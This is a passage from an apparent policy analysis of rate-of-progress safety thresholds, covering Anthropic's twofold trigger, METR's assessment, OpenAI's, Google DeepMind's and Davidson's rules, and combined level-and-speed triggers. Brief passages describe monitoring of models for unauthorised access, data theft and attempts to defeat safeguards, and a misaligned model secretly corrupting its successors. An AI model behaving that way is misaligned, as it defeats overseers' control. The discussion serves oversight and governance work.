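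A system card is poorly suited to this judgment because the rate of capability gains is measured across a series of models, and each card covers only one. In the card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated November 9, Anthropic wrote that it did not think the model had met the threshold, though it called this assessment uncertain. The next day, Anthropic declared in its filing that the threshold had been met. As Zinner points out, both can be true, because the card is about one model and the filing is about where Anthropic expects its research to go.

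### Two versions of the August report

In its August risk report, Anthropic stated that Claude wrote a "large majority" of the code merged into the company's production software, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026). Anthropic also reported that AI assistance had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2".

METR could also read the private version, which was less definite. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version's central estimate was just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but still considered it plausible that the overall factor exceeded 2.

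METR calculated from the private figures that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97. That is 1.5% short of the threshold, and no measurement available to Anthropic could detect a difference that small. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". The public wording was accurate, but it implied a safety margin that the private figures didn't support.

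In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models Anthropic had on July 15 posed a low risk of catastrophe. But METR found it plausible that by then Anthropic had already crossed its threshold, which METR describes as an early warning. Zinner adds that most of the researchers involved at both METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking it had not.

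### METR's eleven weeks inside Anthropic

METR published this review on November 5 together with a broader study, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR had the equivalent of about 2.5 full-time staff working inside the company between August 12 and October 29. They held about 15 interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic supplied free tokens, which METR mostly used to analyse data.

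The staff also saw figures on pretraining and reinforcement learning, Anthropic's analyses of how much AI speeds up its work, and forecasts for a future model. According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), the staff did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models.

Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information from the assessment, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. It said the redactions protected information that could help other developers move faster. METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its own conclusions depended on them, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. METR also cautioned that much of the redacted evidence was open to more than one interpretation, and that researchers at both organisations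 were unsure how to read it.

METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models at around twice the rate seen from March 2024 to October 2025, though it would not have been surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3. The conclusion covers only well-specified tasks. Progress on messier work, where success is hard to define, could have accelerated less.

The main public evidence is the AECI, Anthropic's version of the ECI. METR estimated that scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before then, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable choices in the analysis gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9.

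The threshold of 2 lies near the middle of the 95% interval, so the data can't establish whether Anthropic is above or below it. If a policy required Anthropic to act only when the whole interval was above 2, an equally wide interval would delay action until the estimate reached about 2.5. If the policy required action whenever Anthropic could not rule out a doubling, an estimate of about 1.4 would be enough. Between those two estimates, whether Anthropic must act depends more on where the policy places the burden of proof than on the exact value of k.

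The earlier rate used as the baseline matters almost as much. In a post on METR's chart, the pseudonymous dprkay puts the recent trend at 29 points a year, which implies an earlier rate of about 15. Anterola and colleagues used an earlier rate of 16.4, which would lower the ratio to about 1.8. If the earlier rate had been 14, the ratio would be just above 2.

When METR included models from all developers in the analysis, the ratio fell to 1.4. METR offered two possible explanations. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, in which case part of the acceleration is probably an artefact. Or Anthropic's models may be less tuned to benchmarks than competitors' models, which would be a reason to rely more on the Anthropic-only figure. Bot Mutiny does not report that METR chose between them.

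### Whether Anthropic crossed the line

| Date in 2026 | Source | Judgment |
|---|---|---|
| August | Anthropic's public risk report | Not yet a factor of 2 |
| August | Anthropic's private risk report | Just under 2, but plausibly above it |
| November 2 | Amended share filing | Anthropic "may imminently meet" the threshold |
| November 5 | METR's review | Plausibly crossed by July 15 |
| November 6 | Cotra | Apparently crossed already |
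| November 9 | System card for Mythos 5.2 | Not met by this model, with some uncertainty |
| November 10 | Second amended filing | Met, going by expected future models |

In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) compared METR's findings with the policy's two central conditions, that the doubling occurred and that it can plausibly be attributed to AI, and concluded that Anthropic appeared to have crossed the threshold. Cotra works at METR but didn't take part in the assessment or see the unredacted version.

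The assessments disagree partly because they cover different periods. METR's review concerned July, Cotra's article covered the year to October, and Anthropic's final filing relied on future models. A company slightly below the threshold in July could have been above it in October without anyone having made a mistake. The assessments also require different levels of certainty. "Plausibly crossed" and "probably not crossed" can both be true, and the policy doesn't make clear which should count.

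Anthropic was also becoming less confident that it would notice an acceleration in time. In its original filing on October 26, it warned investors that it might not identify a significant acceleration until after it had happened. A week later, it added that this had already occurred.

The policy's phrase "observe or expect" allows Anthropic to avoid that delay. By declaring the threshold met on the basis of forecasts, Anthropic could act before the new slope was certain. But outsiders can't check the declaration. Anthropic did not identify the future models it had in mind or give the size or date of the expected acceleration, and its forecasts were among the material it had redacted from METR's assessment.

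### OpenAI's gain, a year later

The index could also have accelerated for reasons largely unrelated to AI assistance. nostalgebraist notes that the ECI slope doubled in 2024 for OpenAI but only in late 2025 for Anthropic, and suggests that both accelerations had the same cause. OpenAI's came around the time it introduced reasoning models trained with large-scale reinforcement learning. Nobody credited coding agents for it, because they weren't good enough yet. On this view, Anthropic got the same benefit from this kind of training about a year later.

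This would also explain why the leading edge of the industry hasn't sped up a second time. If AI assistance were enough to double the pace of research, OpenAI might have been expected to accelerate again, since its staff also use AI heavily. Citing a chart from OpenAI, dprkay says a researcher at the company's 90th percentile for token use used $7,500 worth a day in August. The ECI showed no new break up to that month, although OpenAI's pretraining loss did.

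The timing fits less well, because Anthropic released its first reasoning model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, in February 2025, eight months before METR's estimated break. That model scored almost 8 points higher on the AECI than its predecessor with the same pretraining loss, so reinforcement learning was already producing large gains. If nostalgebraist is right, the later break would have to come from reinforcement learning at a much larger scale. METR saw Anthropic's data on this, which is not public.

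METR partly agrees with nostalgebraist about what started the acceleration of late 2025. It thinks factors other than AI probably influenced it, and Anthropic was fairly confident of the same in its August report. Anthropic and nostalgebraist disagree about why the faster pace has lasted. Anthropic believes its models have been a key factor in sustaining it, while nostalgebraist sees no need for a new cause, because OpenAI's faster pace lasted too. Another year of data could help distinguish between these accounts. A one-time change in training should produce a steeper straight line, whereas AI that increasingly speeds up its own development should make the line bend further upwards.

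### A jump from a larger model

A single large gain can look like a faster trend if it falls near the end of the series. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, an analysis of Mythos Preview, suggests that Anthropic may have trained this model with more computation than its earlier trend would predict. This would fit leaked information describing a new tier of models larger than Opus. The pace might then slow with later models, though perhaps not to its earlier rate. The analysis also suggests that Anthropic may optimise more heavily for its own benchmarks, which would exaggerate the jump on its index.

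Mowshowitz notes that, from the released models alone, one could argue that progress jumped once at Mythos and otherwise continued at its old pace. But the unreleased models continue along the steeper line, so a single jump can't explain the whole change, though it could still explain part of it. When dprkay refitted METR's chart with a jump at Mythos and a change of slope, the new slope was 1.63 times the old one. Delaying the change by ten weeks, to allow time for Anthropic's researchers to benefit from the model, gave a ratio of 1.69. Both versions fit the points fairly well and put Anthropic below the threshold.

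The acceleration remains when the Mythos models are left out. The other models, mostly from the Opus line, improved by 34.8 points a year, faster than the 29 in METR's trend. dprkay suggests that Opus was catching up because Anthropic could train it on Mythos's output. This can't last, because at these rates Opus would soon overtake Mythos, the larger model.

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. dprkay wonders whether this refers only to the growth rate, in which case an unusually large Mythos Preview could still explain a jump. Mythos Preview was much better than Opus 4.7. If better algorithms were the reason, Opus 4.7 should have benefited from them too, unless Anthropic trained it with unusually little compute. dprkay tentatively concludes that Anthropic progressed at about 1.5 times its old pace for much of 2026 and reached about 2 times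 only recently.

### How much of the acceleration AI caused

An analyst can measure a slope from scores and dates alone, but attributing it to AI also requires estimating how fast Anthropic would have progressed without AI, which nobody can observe. METR guesses that AI caused a majority of the current acceleration, perhaps about 80%, and calls this judgment substantially uncertain.

The AECI now rises about 14 points a year faster than it did before the break. If 80% of that increase comes from AI, AI contributes about 11 points and other factors about 3. According to METR, other factors played a larger role in late 2025. The slope has been roughly constant since then, so their contribution must have shrunk by about as much as AI's grew. This could have happened if a one-time gain ran out while Claude became more useful. The index would look the same if the original cause had continued,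 so attributing the faster rise to AI requires other evidence, most of which Anthropic redacted.

Cotra approached the problem from the other direction and asked how much faster researchers would have to work to double overall progress:

1. Better algorithms are only one source of capability gains, and training compute is another. If each normally contributes half and compute keeps growing at its old rate, algorithms must improve three times as fast to double the total. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3.
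2. Researchers also need computing power for experiments. If labour and computing power are equally important, labour must grow by the square of the desired speed-up in algorithms, which gives a factor of 4 to 9.
3. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, so sustaining it takes more and more labour. Cotra's rough estimate for the present is a factor of 10.

Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about 12, which is surprisingly close to Cotra's estimate. The match is weak confirmation, because Cotra's estimate could be far off in either direction and METR had already warned about surveys of this kind.

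A more objective measure, the amount of code merged, also supports the view that AI helps a great deal without establishing that it has doubled progress. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as they had from 2021 to 2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, put this figure through several standard economic models, assuming that code quality hadn't changed. Every model implied that coding agents alone had more than doubled researchers' effective output. Others at METR disagree with Kwa's assumptions and conclusion. Even if Kwa is right, doubling effective labour speeds up algorithmic progress by a factor of only about 1.4 under Cotra's assumptions.

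Computing power makes the attribution harder still. Tadepalli argues that when a company's researchers become more productive, the company has a strong incentive to buy more R&D compute to test their additional ideas. After accounting for this, Tadepalli puts AI's share of the acceleration below 50%. In the model of software progress given earlier, if labour and R&D compute grow by the same factor, labour accounts for 55% of the gain on a logarithmic scale. Multiplying this by METR's 80% would put the share from AI's contribution to labour at about 44%. METR's finding about training compute doesn't contradict this, because experimental compute is a separate input.

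The two estimates may reflect different definitions as much as different facts. If Anthropic bought the extra computing power because AI had made it more useful, one could reasonably credit AI with the whole gain. But a regulator deciding whether to limit computing power for R&D would want to count its contribution separately. The policy lists computing power among the alternative explanations but requires only that automation plausibly account for a "substantial part" of the doubling. A share of 44% could meet that condition, as 80% does.

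Hiring is another possible explanation. METR quoted 11 Anthropic researchers, and dprkay counts two who mentioned hiring, one as the largest factor and the other as one of the two largest. Anthropic redacted a third researcher's preferred explanation, disclosing only that it was not AI. Anthropic could reduce the uncertainty by withholding AI assistance from randomly chosen projects and comparing their progress with the rest. This comparison would still miss some of AI's effect, because every project uses code and results that AI helped produce elsewhere.

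### What Anthropic must do at the threshold

If a model could automate entry-level research, the earlier policy would have required Anthropic to identify the most pressing risks from misaligned models and explain how it had reduced them. Version 3 dropped the commitment to pause if the required safeguards weren't ready. In April 2026, Anthropic clarified that it can still pause development whenever it considers this appropriate. Its decision at the end of November to delay its next large training run was therefore voluntary.

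According to Zinner, the July version sets out measures for a company that has reached the threshold. Anthropic plans to record all critical AI development activity and have AI search the records for security threats and suspicious behaviour by staff or AI systems, a state it calls "eyes on everything". The measure addresses a danger Anthropic described to investors, that people may no longer be able to understand and control parts of its research as AI takes over more of the work.

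The company also plans ambitious security research and systematic tests of its models' alignment, including studies of their inner workings. It wants its staff to become better at finding ways around its safeguards than all participants in its bug-bounty programmes combined. Outsiders will review its risk reports, which should describe progress towards these goals. The policy contains stricter recommendations for the whole industry, but Anthropic writes that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

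None of these plans slows progress by itself, and most would be worth pursuing before the threshold is met. When Anthropic declared the threshold met, it was still "evaluating the implications". A developer that still has to work out its response at that point has lost some of the time a rate trigger should provide.

Anthropic also controlled most of the process. It wrote the rule, calculated the index, judged the result and decided which evidence the public could see. METR did provide a check, since its staff found that the public report understated what the private one contained. However, METR published that finding 16 weeks after July 15, the date the report covered. At 29 points a year, Anthropic's models would have gained about 9 points on the index in that time.

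Zinner found the decision only in the paragraph in the share filing, with no announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page. Using forecasts to declare the threshold met put little direct burden on Anthropic, because the policy required no pause. If it had required one, Anthropic would have had a strong reason to treat an estimate of 1.9 as below the threshold.

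## Speed-based thresholds in other policies and proposals

Anthropic set its threshold at twice the earlier pace of progress, and OpenAI set its own at five times. Google DeepMind has a similar clause without a number. Researchers outside the companies had proposed speed rules before Anthropic's acceleration began. One of these would have required much more of Anthropic than its own policy does.

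### OpenAI's fivefold acceleration

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, its second, tracks AI self-improvement alongside biological and cyber risks. A model reaches the High level if it helps OpenAI's researchers as much as giving each of them a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant would have in 2024. It reaches the Critical level if it can fully automate AI research, as shown by either of two signs. The "leading indicator" is an AI agent with superhuman ability as a research scientist. The "lagging indicator" is a generation of improvement, such as from o1 to o3, in a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024, at a pace OpenAI can sustain for several months.

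The lagging indicator is an acceleration rule with k = 5. OpenAI gives the example of a model generation in four weeks, which implies a baseline of 20 weeks. On Anthropic's capability index, o3 scored 6.5 points higher than o1. Gaining 6.5 points every 20 weeks amounts to about 17 points a year, and gaining them every four weeks amounts to about 85. Anthropic's models gain 29 points a year, and METR thinks they are improving at around twice their earlier rate. Three months at OpenAI's threshold would add 21 points, almost the whole gap between GPT-4o and o3, so capabilities could change a great deal before OpenAI had confirmed the acceleration.

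The baseline is also ambiguous. OpenAI announced o3 about two weeks after releasing o1, but released it more than four months after o1. A fifth of the interval between the models is therefore about three days if measured to o3's announcement, or nearly four weeks if measured to its release. *OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* objects that OpenAI defines neither a generational improvement nor "several months", and calls the threshold too permissive. It proposes that OpenAI halt when METR's 50% time horizon passes two months, as judged by an independent body. This level trigger is much clearer, but METR would need far longer tasks than it now has to measure such a horizon.

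OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence and makes a recommendation, the company's leadership accepts or rejects it, and a board committee oversees the decision. Pachocki (2026) argues in *An Alien Mind* that commitments of this kind should become mandatory, with outside auditors, governments or international bodies enforcing them.

At the Critical level, OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. The same wording applies to cybersecurity and has already been tested there. OpenAI released Astra on September 3, 2026, less than four weeks after announcing that the model might have reached the Critical level. A halt under this clause can be short because its length depends on how quickly OpenAI works out its own standard. The framework also lets OpenAI adjust its safeguards if another developer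 releases an equally dangerous system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would have to acknowledge the change publicly, remain more protective than the other developer, and judge that the change did not meaningfully increase the overall risk.

The evidence from 2026 concerns the High level more than the Critical one. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports five sets of self-improvement tests, including one on speeding up the training of a small language model. In another, Astra had to find real bugs in OpenAI's research experiments that had taken experienced researchers hours or days to fix. It scored 78%, below the score OpenAI treats as a sign of High capability. All five measure how well the model does a given task, not how fast OpenAI's models are improving.

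Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, reports OpenAI figures showing that by mid-August its research organisation was using 3.1 workdays of effort by AI agents for every human workday. Taken literally, that gives each researcher three assistants, while the High level describes only one. But the figure doesn't measure how useful the agents' work was. The median researcher spent just over $600 a day on agents, less than a tenth of what those at the 90th percentile spent, so many researchers had much less help than the average suggests. More than half of the successful tasks that took agents four to eight hours needed a person to step in at least once. OpenAI may be close to the High level, but these figures don't show whether its models are improving five times as fast as in 2024, or even twice as fast.

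The clause may soon change. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) called the *Preparedness Framework* the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks, but in August it announced that it would develop the framework further to reflect what future models can do.

### Google DeepMind's clause without a number

Version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, from April 2026, has two critical levels for AI research. A model reaches the automation level if it can do all the work of any Google team focused on improving AI capabilities, at roughly comparable cost. It reaches the acceleration level if Google has used it to speed up AI development, "resulting in AI progress substantially accelerating from historical rates".

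The second clause has the structure of an acceleration rule but lacks a value for k, a time window and a baseline period. It is unclear whether Anthropic's 1.9 would count as substantial. As with Anthropic's threshold, the choice of historical period could matter as much as the multiple. The clause also refers to progress that has already accelerated, whereas Anthropic's threshold covers progress the company expects.

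Google DeepMind can judge a model's ability to do AI research partly from data on its own research. For biological or cyber risks, it assumes that attackers may work harder than its testers to draw out a model's abilities, so it has to test conservatively. It doesn't expect anyone to put significantly more effort into AI research than it does, so its own experience is a reasonable guide.

Google DeepMind recommends the third of RAND's five security levels for models at the acceleration level and the fourth for full automation. The third level may include controls that stop any one person from gaining access to the weights alone. Google DeepMind chose the lower level for acceleration because it expects faster research to come from models embedded in a company's workflows, so the weights would be worth less to a thief. It must also make a case that the risk is acceptable before it releases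 an acceleration-level model or puts it to high-risk use internally. The framework exempts further development from this requirement, so Google DeepMind could train the next model once it considered its security adequate. OpenAI's lagging indicator requires a much larger acceleration, but meeting it would halt development.

The company's own governance bodies make these decisions. An analysis titled *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* finds the update an improvement overall, but calls the new governance section thin and criticises the continued reliance on internal judgment. That reliance matters more with a threshold as vague as "substantially" than it would with a numerical one.

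### Davidson's proposal

Tom Davidson's March 2025 research note for Forethought is more specific than either policy, though he describes it as rough. It concerns software progress, meaning better algorithms, data, prompts and tools rather than more computing power. A developer can measure software progress by how quickly the computation needed to train a model of a given ability falls.

Davidson worries most about very fast progress from software alone because it would remove two restraints on competition. Developers now have to wait for new chips or raise money to buy them, and they can roughly observe how many chips a rival has, so they can rule out that it is racing ahead. With such fast software progress, developers might rush for fear of falling behind, dangerous abilities could arrive faster than anyone could prepare for them, and a company that controlled the equivalent of millions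 of top experts could gain power faster than regulators could respond.

The danger threshold is AI that could make software progress three times as fast as in 2020–23. If training requirements used to halve every year, they would then halve every four months, falling eightfold in a year. Davidson compares this to going from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 in one year without extra training computation, but starting from a model that is already highly capable. AI would probably have to automate more than 75% of research tasks to speed up progress this much.

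Developers should pause if they see either of two warning signs and lack the necessary protections. One is a doubled pace, and it has two conditions:

1. The developer makes three years' worth of software progress, at the 2020–23 rate, in 18 months or less. It should measure this every two months.
2. AI is plausibly the cause. Staff surveys and randomised trials, in which some researchers work without AI, can help to settle this.

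The long window guards against a lucky streak, which is less of a concern if AI is highly likely to be the cause. In that case, one year's worth of progress in six months is enough. A developer that meets the first condition without knowing the cause should still pause temporarily to find out.

The long window delays the alarm. If the pace suddenly triples, then after x months the last 18 months contain 18 + 2x months' worth of progress at the old pace. This reaches 36, which triggers the alarm, when x is 9. By then the developer would have been past the danger threshold for nine months, and its training requirements would have fallen almost fivefold in that time. The six-month version would trigger after three months.

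Davidson's other sign covers this case. The developer picks, for example, ten research tasks and tests whether AI can do at least five of them without help. The tasks can be easy, because the test only has to ensure that a model that fails is very unlikely to be able to triple the pace. If a model passes but the developer doubts that it would speed up research much, the developer can pause, give a few employees access and measure the effect on their work. If the developer then decides to continue, it should review the decision every month for six months and set a harder test.

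The protections are demanding. To continue past a warning sign, a developer would need:

- security that could withstand both a well-resourced state and the developer's own best models
- alignment, confinement and monitoring good enough to stop a misaligned model from secretly corrupting its successors
- a responsible outside organisation that approves high-stakes decisions, including any decision to improve capabilities rapidly

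Davidson gives somewhat lower priority to a limit on the developer's own speed, governance that can put the public before shareholders, and better forecasts of software progress. Davidson's most tentative suggestion is that the developer should use more than twice as much computing power to run AI on alignment research as on capabilities research. The speed limit and the alignment quota would lapse if a less cautious rival were pulling ahead. That exception is understandable, but most developers probably consider at least one rival less cautious than themselves.

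Anthropic may already meet this proposal's first condition, or soon will. Cotra estimates that doubling the overall pace while training compute grows as before requires algorithms to improve two to three times as fast. If METR's estimate of a doubling is right, Anthropic's software progress would have reached at least Davidson's warning sign and, at the top of Cotra's range, the danger threshold. However, Davidson compares progress with 2020–23, whereas METR's baseline starts in March 2024, and Anthropic's faster pace had lasted only about a year when METR reported. That is long enough for the six-month version, but that version depends on how confident one is that AI caused the speedup. At this point, Anthropic's policy called for better records and more security research, while Davidson's would have required a pause unless all the main protections were in place.

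### Requirements that arrive sooner when progress is fast

In *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (*Science*, 2024), Bengio, Hinton and colleagues proposed that governments adopt rules in advance that take effect automatically as AI reaches capability milestones. Strict requirements would apply soon if AI advanced quickly and relax if progress slowed.

The proposal's triggers are fixed capability levels, which faster progress reaches sooner. Suppose a law requires a licence for any model above 180 points on some index, and the best model scores 165. The requirement would take effect in 12 months if scores rose by 15 points a year, and in six months if they rose by 30. Nobody has to measure the rate of progress, choose a baseline or decide whether AI caused the acceleration. But faster progress also leaves governments and developers less time to prepare, and the triggers don't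 change to compensate.

OpenAI's latest proposal, *People must remain in control of the future*, published on November 30, 2026, takes a similar approach. It argues for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Downes (2026) quotes its two principles, that the limits should evolve over time and that developers should have to show that their safeguards are sufficient before they pass "successive capability thresholds". Downes, who writes about technology and education, considers this a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. At the least, an evolving limit constrains a developer only if someone else decides when it moves.

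| Proposal | What it measures | Baseline | Duration | Who decides | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, lagging indicator | Time per model generation, five times as fast | Equivalent progress in 2024 | Several months | Company leadership, with board oversight | Halt until the company has specified Critical safeguards |
| Google DeepMind, acceleration level | AI progress, "substantially" faster because of AI | Historical rates | Unspecified | Internal governance bodies | Tighter security, and a safety case before deployment |
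| Forethought, doubled pace | Software progress, twice as fast and plausibly because of AI | 2020–23 | 18 months, or six if AI is very likely the cause | The developer | Pause unless the protections are in place |
| Bengio and colleagues | Capability milestones | None needed | None needed | Governments | Stricter requirements |

### Clauses about unexpected jumps

The speed clauses in the policies of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all concern the overall pace of AI progress or research. A model could become far better at one dangerous skill in a single training run without triggering any of these clauses. The policies of the other nine developers on METR's list may differ.

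Astra is a recent example of a large gain in one field. Irregular, a company that tests AI models for offensive cyber skills, gave it 226 challenges in finding and exploiting flaws in real software and hardware. According to OpenAI, Astra solved 86, up from 34 for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. On longer simulated attacks, the average success rate rose from 27% to 59%. OpenAI called this a jump, but a level trigger, the Critical threshold for cybersecurity, set off the response. A surprise rule might have fired too, depending on what OpenAI had forecast.

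OpenAI and Google DeepMind both have clauses that mention large gains, and both use them to decide which models to test. OpenAI's framework automatically covers every frontier model it plans to release. It normally leaves out minor updates and distilled models, which are smaller models trained to imitate larger ones, but includes them if they show "unexpectedly significant increases in capability". The rule has no written forecast to compare against, so someone has to decide afterwards whether a gain was unexpected. If it was, the model goes through the standard tests, and safeguards follow only if it has reached one of the capability thresholds.

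If OpenAI's forecasts and threat models suggest that a model could pose a severe risk before release, OpenAI selects a checkpoint during training to assess. This clause covers dangers OpenAI has foreseen, but it gives the company no reason to look for a jump in capabilities that its forecasts missed.

Google DeepMind compares new versions of a model with the last version it fully assessed, using general benchmarks and features such as the model's size. It repeats the full assessment if the new version has meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance, and if this could undermine the reasons for considering the model safe. The comparison does not depend on how long the gain took or whether anyone predicted it. It also happens after a post-training run has finished, which is too late to stop a jump during the run.

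OpenAI does have alarms that work during a run, but they detect misconduct. OpenAI explained in August 2026 that detectors inspect a model's internal activity at every token it produces and pass possible problems to more powerful automated investigators, which check for signs such as unauthorised access, data theft and attempts to defeat safeguards. If a serious breach seems likely, the system pages staff, who are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. The monitoring adds about 20% to the computing cost of running the models it covers. OpenAI requires it for all reinforcement learning with tools on models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol.

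A capability alarm could use the same default, under which work stops unless staff can explain the result. Staff would need more than 30 minutes, since a capability test can take days, but the alarm would go off much less often than a detector that runs on every token.

A rule about jumps could also be part of incident reporting. OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI*, from September 2026, calls for common measurements and incident-reporting protocols. If such a protocol covered large gains that a developer had failed to predict, the reports would gradually build the record of past jumps that anyone setting a threshold now lacks. A report would also be far less disruptive than a halt, so a fairly high rate of false alarms would be tolerable.

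### Good reasons and neglect

Developers have some good reasons to tie their speed clauses to research rather than individual skills. Faster research shortens the time available for every safeguard, while a jump in one skill usually affects one kind of risk. If the skill is dangerous and the developer tests for it, a level trigger should catch the model, as it did with Astra. Individual skills are also harder to forecast than broad averages, and a rule triggered by every unexpected jump would fire constantly.

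These are convincing arguments against halting a run over a single surprising score, but they don't justify leaving surprises out of a policy, particularly when developers expect them. Pachocki writes that OpenAI's large training runs are experiments whose results sometimes surprise the company, and he expects further jumps at least as large as those of the past three years. A level trigger protects against a jump only in skills the developer has thought to test, and only once it has run the tests.

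Difficulty of measurement is also a weak reason not to adopt a surprise rule, because the clauses that developers did adopt are hard to apply too. Anthropic and METR spent months on a single ratio and could still only guess how much of the acceleration AI had caused. A surprise rule for one skill needs a forecast but no estimate of the cause. The forecast would be poor for many skills, but a developer could start with the few dangerous skills it already tests and require only an extra evaluation when a score falls outside the expected range.

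Part of the gap therefore seems to come from neglect. OpenAI's policy already treats some models differently if their gains are unexpected, but it doesn't require anyone to write down what gains they expect. Doing so before each run would take little work, and the Safety Advisory Group could then check whether a gain was unexpected without relying on memory.

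## Rules that combine speed with distance to a limit

A developer doesn't have to choose between watching level and watching speed. It can act when the estimated time until its models reach a dangerous level is shorter than its response time:

act if (L − C) / s < R

L is the dangerous level, C is the latest score, s is the recent slope and R is the response time. If R is six months, the rule fires for Dogwood's predecessor in the first section's table, which was four months from the dangerous level, but not for Birch, which was 14 months away. It also fires for Cedar's predecessor, which was improving slowly but was only 3 points below the dangerous level.

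Acting can simply mean starting work on the safeguards, which costs far less than halting a training run.

### Ten points from the limit

Suppose a developer's best model is 10 index points below the limit, and evaluating it and installing safeguards takes six months. If capability grows by 15 points a year, roughly the pace of Anthropic's models before October 2025, the developer has eight months, two more than it needs. At the more recent pace of Anthropic's models, 29 points a year, it has about four months, and the safeguards are about two months late. A level trigger set 10 points below the limit therefore leaves enough time only at the slower pace.

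Multiplying both sides of the rule by the slope gives another way to write it:

act if L − C < s × R

The right-hand side is how far below the limit the alarm should sound. It is 7.5 points at the slower pace and 14.5 at the faster one, so the rule works like a level trigger whose threshold drops as progress speeds up. If progress stops, the rule becomes an ordinary level trigger.

The slope is uncertain, but the developer only needs to know whether it is above 20 points a year, the speed that covers 10 points in six months. If the estimate is 15 with a standard error of 4, there is about an 11% chance that the true slope is above 20 and the developer is already late. If the estimate is 29 with the same error, there is about a 1% chance that the developer still has enough time.

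METR's interval for Anthropic's acceleration ran from 1.5 to 2.8 times the earlier rate. If the earlier rate was 15 points a year, the new rate is between about 23 and 42 points a year, which leaves three to five months before the limit. The rule would require action anywhere in that interval, although the interval was too wide to show whether Anthropic had passed its twofold threshold. The developer also doesn't need to work out how much of the acceleration AI caused.

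A jump is harder to deal with. If the next model gains 5 points in a single step, the remaining time falls to four months at the slower pace and two at the faster one. The rule fires as soon as the developer measures the jump, but by then even the slower case is two months late. The developer can prepare for this by adding a reserve J for one unexpected jump. It also needs to allow for the interval T between tests, because if it doesn't act now, its next chance comes only at the next test:

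act if L − C < s × (R + T) + J

| | 15 points a year | 29 points a year |
|---|---|---|
| Time left with 10 points to go | 8 months | 4 months |
| Time left after a 5-point jump | 4 months | 2 months |
| Alarm distance, six-month response | 7.5 points | 14.5 points |
| With a 5-point reserve | 12.5 points | 19.5 points |
| With the reserve and tests every three months | 16 points | 27 points |

If no jump comes, the safeguards will be ready two to four months earlier than necessary because of the reserve, which is a small drawback if they take few resources to maintain.

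Choosing the size of the reserve, J, is largely guesswork. OpenAI's models gained 15.5 points on Anthropic's index in the seven months between GPT-4o and o1. That is about 7 points more than a steady rate of 15 points a year would have given, so a reserve of 5 would have been too small.

A jump also inflates the measured slope. Over a six-month window, a 5-point jump would raise a slope of 15 points a year to 25, and the developer would estimate 2.4 months left instead of 4. This error is on the safe side, and it disappears once the jump drops out of the window.

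### Buffers measured in effective compute

Early scaling policies approximated this rule with a fixed buffer and a fixed testing schedule. Anthropic's first policy, from September 2023, required tests after every fourfold increase in effective compute, including during training runs. It also required tests every three months to catch gains from fine-tuning and better tools. The company aimed to set its warning thresholds a factor of six in effective compute below the level of concern. This buffer was larger than the fourfold testing interval so that training could continue during the evaluations.

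In the worst case, a model is just below the alarm threshold at one test, and its effective compute grows fourfold before the next. It is then only a factor of 1.5 below the dangerous level. If the second test takes place on day 60 of a run that uses computing power at a constant rate, the model reaches the dangerous level on day 90. A data centre twice as fast would cut the remaining 30 days to 15.

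The thirty-day buffer only had to cover the evaluation. It was too short to develop new safeguards, but Anthropic would pause training if a model set off the alarm before the required security measures were ready. If the model had already passed the dangerous level, Anthropic would lock down the weights immediately and consider deleting them.

Google DeepMind chose wider intervals in May 2024. It aimed to test its models after every sixfold increase in effective compute, which it estimated was roughly equivalent to making a model 2 to 2.5 times larger, and after every three months of fine-tuning progress. It planned to design the tests to raise an alarm before a model came within one such interval of a critical level. If this buffer was no larger than the interval between tests, a model that narrowly avoided an alarm in one test could reach the critical level just as the next test began.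 Google DeepMind could have prevented this by setting its alarms earlier, but the policy didn't require it to.

NAVER (2024), a South Korean internet company, also used a factor of six. It planned to test its most capable systems for loss of human control every three months, or sooner if performance rose sixfold. It didn't define sixfold performance, and a model that scores 20% on a test can't score six times higher. NAVER suggested that computing power could be the indicator, which would make its rule similar to Google DeepMind's. But it didn't set a dangerous capability level for this risk or a buffer below that level, so the rule determined when to test without establishing how much time would remain before a model became dangerous.

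Unlike a calendar, a schedule based on compute automatically brings tests forward when a developer scales up faster, but it can miss gains from reinforcement learning. Anthropic's 2023 policy suggested tracking effective compute through measures such as the loss on a test set. GPT-4o and o1 had the same pretraining loss, so a rule requiring tests after a fourfold increase in effective compute, measured by that loss, wouldn't have required a test of o1. Only the tests scheduled every three months would have covered it. The policy said that more dangerous models might need a larger buffer because of the pace of progress after pretraining.

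### What replaced the fixed numbers

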